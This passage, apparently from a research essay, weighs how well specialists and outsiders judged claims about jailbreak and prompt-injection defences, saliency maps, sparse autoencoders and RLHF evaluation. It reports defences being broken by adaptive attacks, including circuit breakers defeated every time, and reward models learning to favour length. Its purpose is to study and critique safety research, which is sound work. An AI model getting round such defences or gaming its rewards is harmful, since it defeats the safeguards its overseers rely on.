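Specialists both made and refuted these claims, and some had published the relevant warnings in advance. *Position* (2025), a paper from within the field, argues in its full title that this kind of research on language models "is not making any progress". An average over all robustness researchers would include these critics, so the record can't show that specialists as a group were too trusting.

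Perhaps the real divide is between people who build defences and people who test them. Carlini (2020) argues in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that someone who has spent six months on a defence has little to gain from breaking it, because conferences rarely accept negative results. Attachment to one's own study would also discourage attempts to break it. Carlini doesn't suspect bad faith, and also thinks good tests are difficult and slow.

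Even diligent researchers could end up publishing mostly weak defences. Suppose they develop 100 defences, of which ten are strong, and their own tests catch 80% of the weak ones. They discard 72 and publish 28, of which 18 are weak. A defence that passed therefore has a 36% chance of being strong (10 out of 28). An author who ignores how rare strong defences are might put the chance at 80%, because the tests catch 80% of weak defences. An outsider could make the same mistake.

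But the builders and testers are often the same people. Aleksander Mądry helped develop adversarial training and also helped break the thirteen defences. Two members of the 2025 team, Chawin Sitawarin and Sander Schulhoff, helped break defences they had worked on themselves. David Wagner, who co-wrote the 2017 and 2018 tests, later helped build two of the twelve defences broken in 2025, so experience in breaking defences evidently doesn't guarantee that one's own will last. Carlini and Florian Tramèr have helped build a defence called CaMeL, which is one of the targets in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*. If there is a divide, it depends more on a person's role in a given project than on what kind of researcher they are.

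Testers have been too optimistic about defences as well, though the evidence here is only two recorded expectations. Tramèr and colleagues initially believed that one of the thirteen defences they tested would resist their attacks, since its authors "seemed to have done everything right". They then cut the robust accuracy of one version from 30% to 11% and of another from 55% to 37%. Carlini expected to find that defences had "undeniably" improved since 2018, but they were failing in much the same way as before.

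Testers' published successes can also make them look like better judges than they are, because a tester who fails to break a defence has little to publish. To correct for this, we would need to know how often testers expected to break a defence and couldn't.

Researchers who build defences have started to do more of the testing themselves. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) proposes a new defence and reports that leading rivals with low failure rates on fixed tests failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive attacks, on a set of 40 vulnerable cases. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) proposes another and measures how far fixed benchmarks overstate the protection such defences give. Builders still have a reason to be harder on rival defences than on their own,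 and the 2020 results show that they can include adaptive attacks and still miss the ones that work. It would be a good sign if these defences survived other people's attacks.

A direct check would be to ask the same researchers to forecast whether their own defences and other people's will be broken. If they overrated only their own, a funder could avoid most of the problem by consulting specialists who didn't work on the defence, but if they overrated other people's too, the funder would need to consult people outside the subfield.

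### What outsiders thought at the time

The little evidence about outsiders doesn't suggest that they were more sceptical. The practised forecasters in Steinhardt's contest slightly overestimated robust accuracy on adversarial CIFAR-10. Peer reviewers had accepted the defences that were broken in 2018 and 2020. Carlini notes that each major conference was receiving 50 to 100 defence papers, too many for the available experts, so some reviewers probably came from outside the topic. But reviewers may accept a paper because it is interesting, without being sure that it is right.

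Circuit breakers, a training method meant to interrupt a model when it starts to produce something harmful, are a clearer case. In June 2024, soon after the paper on them appeared, davidad, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, publicly predicted that jailbreaks would be solved by the end of the year. Davidad was citing other people's research, and so looks more like a generalist than a specialist here. The prediction prompted a play-money market on Manifold, *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* (2024). Davidad and the market's creator both bet on yes, while at least one sceptic kept betting on no. One commenter wrote that making language models robust was "looking much easier" than it had been for image classifiers.

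The optimists had some evidence. In a public contest to jailbreak 25 models, only two showed significant resistance, according to AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* Both used circuit breakers and came from Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest. Commenters on the market objected that these models also refused harmless requests, such as instructions for growing roses. In 2025, an attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 100% of the time against circuit breakers on a standard set of harmful requests. Gray Swan's models combined circuit breakers with other protections, so they may have been harder to break.

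The market later put the chance of a solution at 4%, but that is weak evidence of what traders believed in June. The price also depended on whether three prominent figures would publicly declare the problem solved, which is a different question from whether a particular defence would survive. The episode shows that an informed person outside the subfield could be much too optimistic about a defence, but one person can't represent outsiders in general.

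Conference reviews could provide a larger sample. ICLR publishes its reviews, including each reviewer's score and confidence rating. Someone could collect the reviews of every defence paper submitted in a given year, including rejected ones, and run the same strong attacks on all the defences with working code. The organisers, who know the reviewers' identities, could classify them as specialists or generalists without revealing their names. If generalists gave higher scores than specialists to the defences that the attacks broke, and similar scores to those they did not break, then generalists were the more trusting group.

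New defences allow a cleaner comparison of specialists and generalists because researchers can collect forecasts before the attacks. Each forecaster would estimate the chance that a specific version of a defence keeps attack success below, say, 10% for a year against attackers with a fixed budget. The attacking team would also have to publish its results for the defences it failed to break.

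## Interpretability and RLHF: findings that were later revised

Claims in interpretability and RLHF are harder to refute clearly than claims that a defence works, which an attacker can disprove by breaking the defence. Researchers have more often found that an effect was real but meant less than they had thought, or that a simpler method worked as well. In nearly every case, specialists were the first to publish the problem, and sometimes they had built or promoted the method themselves.

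### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. If the model recognises a bird, the map might highlight the bird's outline. By 2018, researchers had many ways to make these maps and often judged them by how convincing they looked.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on the model at all. They replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left. A map that explains what the model learned should then look completely different. In a second test, they trained a model on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

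GradCAM passed, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the model's output. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed even when every weight was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without any trained model. Other methods gave mixed results. The numbers in their maps changed a lot, but the bird in the image was still visible, so a person could have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

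The team, which included interpretability specialists, wrote that the result surprised them. But they also cited other specialists who had already published doubts. Nie and colleagues, for example, had argued from theory that Guided Backpropagation mostly recovers part of the input image.

GradCAM passed the randomization tests in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" and Guided GradCAM failed them, though both methods came from the same paper. A forecaster who trusted all saliency maps, or distrusted all of them, would have been wrong about one of the two. To predict both results, a forecaster had to know that Guided GradCAM multiplies GradCAM's map by Guided Backpropagation's map.

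Later work supported the test but narrowed its conclusion. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) again found that methods that leave the gradient calculation unmodified do respond to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the result depends on the task. In its experiments, which used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. The method may be more useful than the 2018 result suggested, although if it works only on specially built images, it is little help in checking a medical model. The test was still in use in 2025, when *Disentangling Visual Transformers* applied it to a new method.

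### The hopes for sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. One explanation is that the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. If only a few concepts are active at a time, a suitable method might separate the concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to do this. It approximates the model's activations at one point, *x*, as *x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ. Each *d* is a direction in a large dictionary that the SAE learns, and each *z* is the strength of that direction in the current text. Training penalises the SAE for reconstructing *x* badly and for using many directions at once. Researchers call these directions features, and they hoped that each would match a concept the model uses. If so, an auditor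 could look for a deception feature and see when it was active.

In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. It also briefly released a version with the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature turned up, which made it keep mentioning the bridge. The same year, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs were "an effective technique" for discovering interpretable features. In a progress update, DeepMind's interpretability team described scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals.

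An SAE feature that looks meaningful may not be useful, and a useful feature may not be one of the model's real concepts. Critics and defenders of SAEs have often failed to address each other's arguments because they had different claims in mind.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised with kinds of jailbreak that were not in the detector's training data. A linear probe is a much simpler method, which adds up a model's activations with weights learned from labelled examples. It worked almost perfectly, even on the new jailbreaks.

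A detector based on a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. One based on about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the SAE had apparently lost relevant information.

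The team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority and guessed that the field had invested too much in them. Seven of the eight people who wrote the optimistic 2024 paper also signed the negative report. They were surprised that SAEs did worse than linear probes, so they had overrated the method, but they designed the test that changed their minds. They kept SAEs as a tool. SAEs had helped them find misleading patterns in their training data, such as formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts. Removing these patterns may have helped the linear probe too, which would make the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

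Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They expected SAEs to help most under difficult conditions, such as very few examples or many wrong labels, because a detector built from meaningful concepts should be harder to mislead. They picked whichever of five standard methods did best on held-out examples, then checked whether adding SAEs to the options improved the final result.

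With plenty of balanced data, a user who had the option of an SAE picked it for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. An extra option can lower performance because the method that looks best on the held-out examples sometimes does so by chance, a problem that Smith and Winkler described. SAEs gave no consistent benefit with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. Where the labels were noisy or the test examples differed from the training examples, an ordinary linear probe did better than an SAE in a direct comparison.

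Two members of the DeepMind team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, were co-authors, so these two negative results are not fully independent. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write, "we really wanted SAEs to win!" Promising results had misled them several times, and each time the advantage disappeared when they found a stronger baseline. Outsiders who read only the early results could easily have made the same mistake.

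### Tests with random models and random features

Heap and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind the saliency test to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as features from trained models.

Even a random model turns the word "dog" into different activations from the word "tax", so an SAE can find a feature that responds to "dog". That feature is easy to describe but shows nothing about what the model learned in training. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title identifies the metrics as the problem, which is fairer, because the experiment does not rule out that SAEs find something extra in a trained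 model.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but randomized parts of the SAE. They compared these SAEs with fully trained ones on standard tests.

| Test (higher is better) | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
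| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making a targeted change to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The small differences are strong evidence that a good score on these tests does not show that an SAE has found the model's real concepts. But one of the "random" versions tested was only partly random. Each direction could move away from its random starting point as long as its cosine similarity with that point stayed at 0.8 or higher. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, the learned part of a direction could be up to three-quarters as long as its random part, so the SAE could still learn quite a lot.

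Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features so they could count how many an SAE recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them. Those three designs still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which researchers might have taken as a sign of success. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43% of the features. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none. A forecaster therefore needs to know which SAE design a paper used, as with the two versions of GradCAM.

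Well-known SAE researchers had already disputed the most ambitious claim, that SAE features are the basic units of a model's thinking. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, showed that some features split into others, such as a feature for Einstein that split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Nanda was a co-author of this paper too. The paper suggests that SAEs may still be useful tools if their size is chosen to suit the task.

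### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

One of the negative results has since turned out to be partly wrong. SAEs had performed far worse than simple baselines on AXBench, a benchmark that compares ways of steering a model. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that the features had bad labels. If a feature labelled "baseball" actually responds to any sport, turning it up will produce text about the wrong thing, even if the feature works well.

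They relabelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. For each tag, they looked for a feature that was active in most posts with the tag and few without it. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas AXBench had used one strength for all. SAEs then did nearly as well as LoRA, a common way of finetuning a model with little compute, but still worse than asking the model to write about the topic.

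In their rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so their results show that some SAE features steer well, but not that a typical one does. Better labels also improved the results of prompting, perhaps because the new topics were clearer. Still, SAEs did come close to finetuning on this benchmark, so a prediction in early 2025 that they never would would have been too pessimistic.

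Research on SAEs has continued, and Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers work on SAEs and related methods. *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, an ICLR 2026 paper, uses SAE features to predict how training a model on one kind of task will affect its performance on others. The most defensible view now seems to be that SAEs are useful for exploring a model and suggesting hypotheses, but have not given researchers a reliable list of the model's concepts.

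### What insiders and outsiders said beforehand

Some specialists had been sceptical well before the negative results. In an interview with Filan (2023), Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT working on interpretability and adversarial attacks, asked how anyone could tell whether interpretability was making progress. Casper also published numerical forecasts, which is rare in this field.

On 5 May 2024, Casper gave probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces the list. The first three items were modest, such as showing that people find the features coherent, and he gave them 99%, 95% and 80%. The other seven were harder, such as editing arbitrary behaviours or finding and fixing a new bug, and he gave them between 5% and 25%. In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) judged that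 the paper did the first three and none of the rest.

That gives a Brier score of about 0.02 (lower is better). Casper expected 3.74 of the ten to happen on average, so even this critic was slightly too optimistic. The score is impressive but slightly overstates Casper's forecasting skill, because some items were very easy to predict and Casper judged which of the ten had happened. The forecasts were also about what a paper would contain, not whether its findings would hold up.

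Casper's later view was less pessimistic. In autumn 2024, Nanda posted a public forecasting question on whether SAEs or a similar method would beat baselines at a practical task within a year. The forecast stood at 63%, which Casper thought was too low. One clear success anywhere could have been enough for a "yes", so a high forecast did not mean Casper expected SAEs to win most comparisons. But Casper's response shows that someone can criticise a field for years without being pessimistic about every question in it.

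Traders on the Manifold market bet on whether at least eight of Casper's ten items would happen within a year. The price was 16% at one point, and the market later resolved to "no". The market is weak evidence of what outsiders believed, because it had only 15 to 18 traders, they used play money, and some of them may have been interpretability researchers.

Some outsiders were much more optimistic than the specialists. Casper's post *EIS XIII* discusses a policy memo claiming that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Commenters on the post attributed the statement to the venture capital firm a16z and pointed out that Anthropic's own researchers had not claimed this. Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's interpretability work, had told *The New York Times* that many challenges remained. An investor in AI companies has an interest in telling governments that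 a safety problem is solved, so the memo may not reflect what anyone at the firm believed.

Casper thought that Anthropic's publicity had encouraged such misunderstandings and accused the company of relying on hand-picked examples. Several commenters defended the research, arguing that it was important to learn whether SAEs worked on large models at all and that only a company with such a model could run the experiment. Both sides had a point, because the paper showed that SAEs could find interesting features at that scale but did not compare SAEs with simpler ways of changing a model's behaviour.

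Outside critics became more prominent after DeepMind's negative report. Two months later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that trying to explain a large model neuron by neuron was like predicting the weather by tracking molecules, and that more than a decade of work had produced almost no useful results. Hendrycks writes that he has pointed out the limits of interpretability for years, so the essay is not just hindsight, but its evidence on SAEs came from the specialists' own tests.

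Hendrycks also has a stake in this debate, because the essay recommends representation engineering, a rival approach Hendrycks helped develop. It looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons. AXBench found that prompting beat representation-based steering methods in general, so representation engineering has some of the same difficulties.

The essay makes some failures sound broader than they were. The AI Frontiers version says saliency maps "barely changed" when researchers randomised the model, although plain gradients and GradCAM had passed that test. That version correctly reports that DeepMind had lowered the priority of SAEs, but the newsletter version says DeepMind had lowered the priority of mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

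*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an earlier sceptical essay, questioned whether anyone in industry used GradCAM. This criticism differs from Adebayo and colleagues' because a saliency map can reflect the model accurately and still not help anyone. The essay says that some of its early objections were "based on feeling".

In response to the broader pessimism about SAEs, *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* agrees that they were overhyped but disputes that they are a dead end. The DeepMind team also wrote that it is very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. The improved steering results from 2026 suggest that at least one apparent flaw was fixable.

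### Longer answers in RLHF

The problem in RLHF was different. Part of a method's measured improvement came from making answers longer, which nobody had meant to reward. People often prefer longer answers, perhaps because they contain more information or just look more thorough. A reward model trained on those preferences can learn to reward length, and the language model then learns to write more.

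Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied how much of the gain from RLHF came from answer length. They used three preference datasets, covering general questions, technical questions, and assistant-style conversations. Most of the increase in reward came from longer answers. When they replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded only length, they still got most of the improvement over the model before RLHF.

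Another language model judged the improvement instead of human raters. If that model also rates long answers more highly, a rule that rewards length will look better than it should. The experiment therefore shows that the usual measurements could not distinguish longer answers from better ones, but it doesn't show that RLHF improves only length. Human feedback was also not the only source of the problem, because a language model generated one of the three sets of preferences.

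RLHF specialists had seen the problem three years earlier. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. Its summaries were longer than the ones people had written, so the researchers estimated how much the extra length had helped. Adjusting for length lowered the model's win rate by about five percentage points, but raters still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, so length explained only part of their preference.

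Many later studies of chatbots did not adjust for length, partly because they relied on automatic rankings that didn't. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrected one of the most popular rankings, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Asking the reference model to be verbose raised its win rate against its own normal answers from 50% to 64%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 23%. After a statistical correction for length, the range was only 42% to 52%. The corrected ranking also agreed more closely with the votes of people who compared chatbots online.

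Yann Dubois had helped create the original ranking, so this is another case of specialists correcting their own work. The warning was published in 2020, but many other researchers kept using uncorrected scores. There are no recorded forecasts from outsiders. Anyone who has marked student essays might have guessed that length would impress the judges, but an outsider who saw only a win rate could not have known that the model's answers had become longer.

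### Random and wrong rewards

The next two cases concern reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, which is related to RLHF but involves no human ratings. A model tries to solve a mathematics problem, a program compares its answer with the known solution, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded. This check should be much harder to game than a human rating.

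In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether its answers were correct. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems.

| What training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
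| Particular wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Nothing consistent (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards gave a Qwen model almost three-quarters of the gain it got from correct ones. The same rewards often didn't help models from other families, such as Meta's Llama. Many papers at the time tested new training methods mainly on Qwen models, so a gain that looked like evidence for a new reward might have appeared with almost any reward.

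Random rewards should have no effect on average, because they encourage good and bad attempts equally. Shao and colleagues traced part of the improvement they had seen with random rewards to clipping, a standard step that limits how far each update can change the model. Clipping can favour whatever the model already tends to do. This model often solved problems by writing out code without running it, and it did better when it used this method. The share of answers that used code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. When the team removed the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement.

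Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed a simpler explanation, that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, the model completed the rest word for word about 55% of the time. It could not do this for problems published after its release. They then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in its training data. On these, correct rewards consistently improved the model, while random and wrong rewards did not.

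Both explanations could be true, because training could make a model more likely to use a habit that works and to recall answers it has seen. Neither contradicts the main finding about automatically checked rewards, since correct rewards still taught the model something on new problems. Contrary to the earlier claim, however, a large gain on a well-known benchmark does not show that the reward caused the learning.

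Specialists found this problem too. Nathan Lambert, one of Shao's co-authors, had led earlier work that popularised this kind of training. Two months before *Spurious Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) warned in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that Qwen's base models could solve many problems before any reinforcement learning, especially without the usual prompt template. They also found that a popular training algorithm made wrong answers longer, so length can distort results even when no human rates the answers.

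### Gains that shrank against proper baselines

Some reported gains from training with automatically checked rewards were small enough to be noise. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-tested recent models under the same conditions. Scores changed with the prompt format, the software, the hardware and the random seed, a number that determines which of its possible answers a model gives. On small benchmarks, the standard deviation of a single model's score across seeds was typically 5 to 15 percentage points.

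AIME 2024, a popular benchmark, has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. If a model has an independent 30% chance of getting each question right, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 30), or about 8 points. The difference between two such models then has a standard deviation of about 12 points, so a 10-point gain reported after running each model once may be due to chance.

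In the fair comparison, most of the reinforcement learning methods gave only modest improvements, far below the original claims, and some did worse on newer problems. One model, DeepScaleR, still showed a clear gain. Supervised finetuning, a simpler method that trains models on worked solutions, also held up well, so the results don't show that training for reasoning fails in general. Hochlehnert and colleagues mostly re-tested methods for improving small open models, and their results don't apply directly to the much larger training runs at leading companies.

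The baselines in some papers were also too low. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) checked seven papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that the original models could score higher than reported. If a model scores 64% with a suitable prompt but a paper reports 49%, a method that brings it to 70% appears to add 21 points instead of six. Training may have taught the model little more than how to present its answers, which a better prompt could have achieved without training. The size of the random-reward effect is therefore uncertain, although the contrast between Qwen and other models remains.

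This is the best example of outsiders finding a problem. Several members of Hochlehnert's team were better known for work on computer vision and benchmarks than for reinforcement learning. They needed to check seeds, baselines and sample sizes, which any good machine learning researcher can do. But reinforcement learning specialists had already given the same warning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the results looked like those of two different algorithms.

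### Comparison with adversarial robustness

Most of the revised findings in interpretability and RLHF still hold in part but show less than was first claimed, whereas many claims that a defence stops attacks failed after one good attack. GradCAM still passes its test, some SAE features steer well, human feedback still improves summaries after adjusting for length, and correct rewards still help on new problems. A specialist who thought these results were likely to replicate would often have been right, but would often have been wrong to expect the methods to beat a simple baseline or reveal the model's real concepts.

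Researchers in these two subfields also seem to have corrected their own work more often. Other teams broke most of the failed defences, whereas the DeepMind team tested its own favoured method and Dubois helped fix a ranking he had helped create. This is some evidence that specialists can give up a method they have invested in. But the DeepMind researchers worked for a large company and could move on to other interpretability projects. A PhD student with a half-finished thesis on SAEs would have had much more to lose.

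The specialists' most serious mistake was probably neglecting warnings already published in their own subfields. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 why interpretability researchers should compare a trained model with a random one, but this check was still not routine for SAEs in 2025. Earlier warnings about length and random seeds were also neglected, as were warnings about adaptive attacks in robustness research. Outsiders who knew the old warnings could have noticed the missing checks without understanding the newest methods.

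We don't know how often findings in interpretability and RLHF fail, because nobody has re-tested a random sample of them, and the cases here are well known because something went wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks don't solve this problem, since they all test one family of methods. We also lack a good sample of outsiders. The policy memo was far too optimistic about interpretability, and Hendrycks and Hiscott were probably too pessimistic about it. Averaging the two views might give a reasonable forecast, but it would hide how far off both were.
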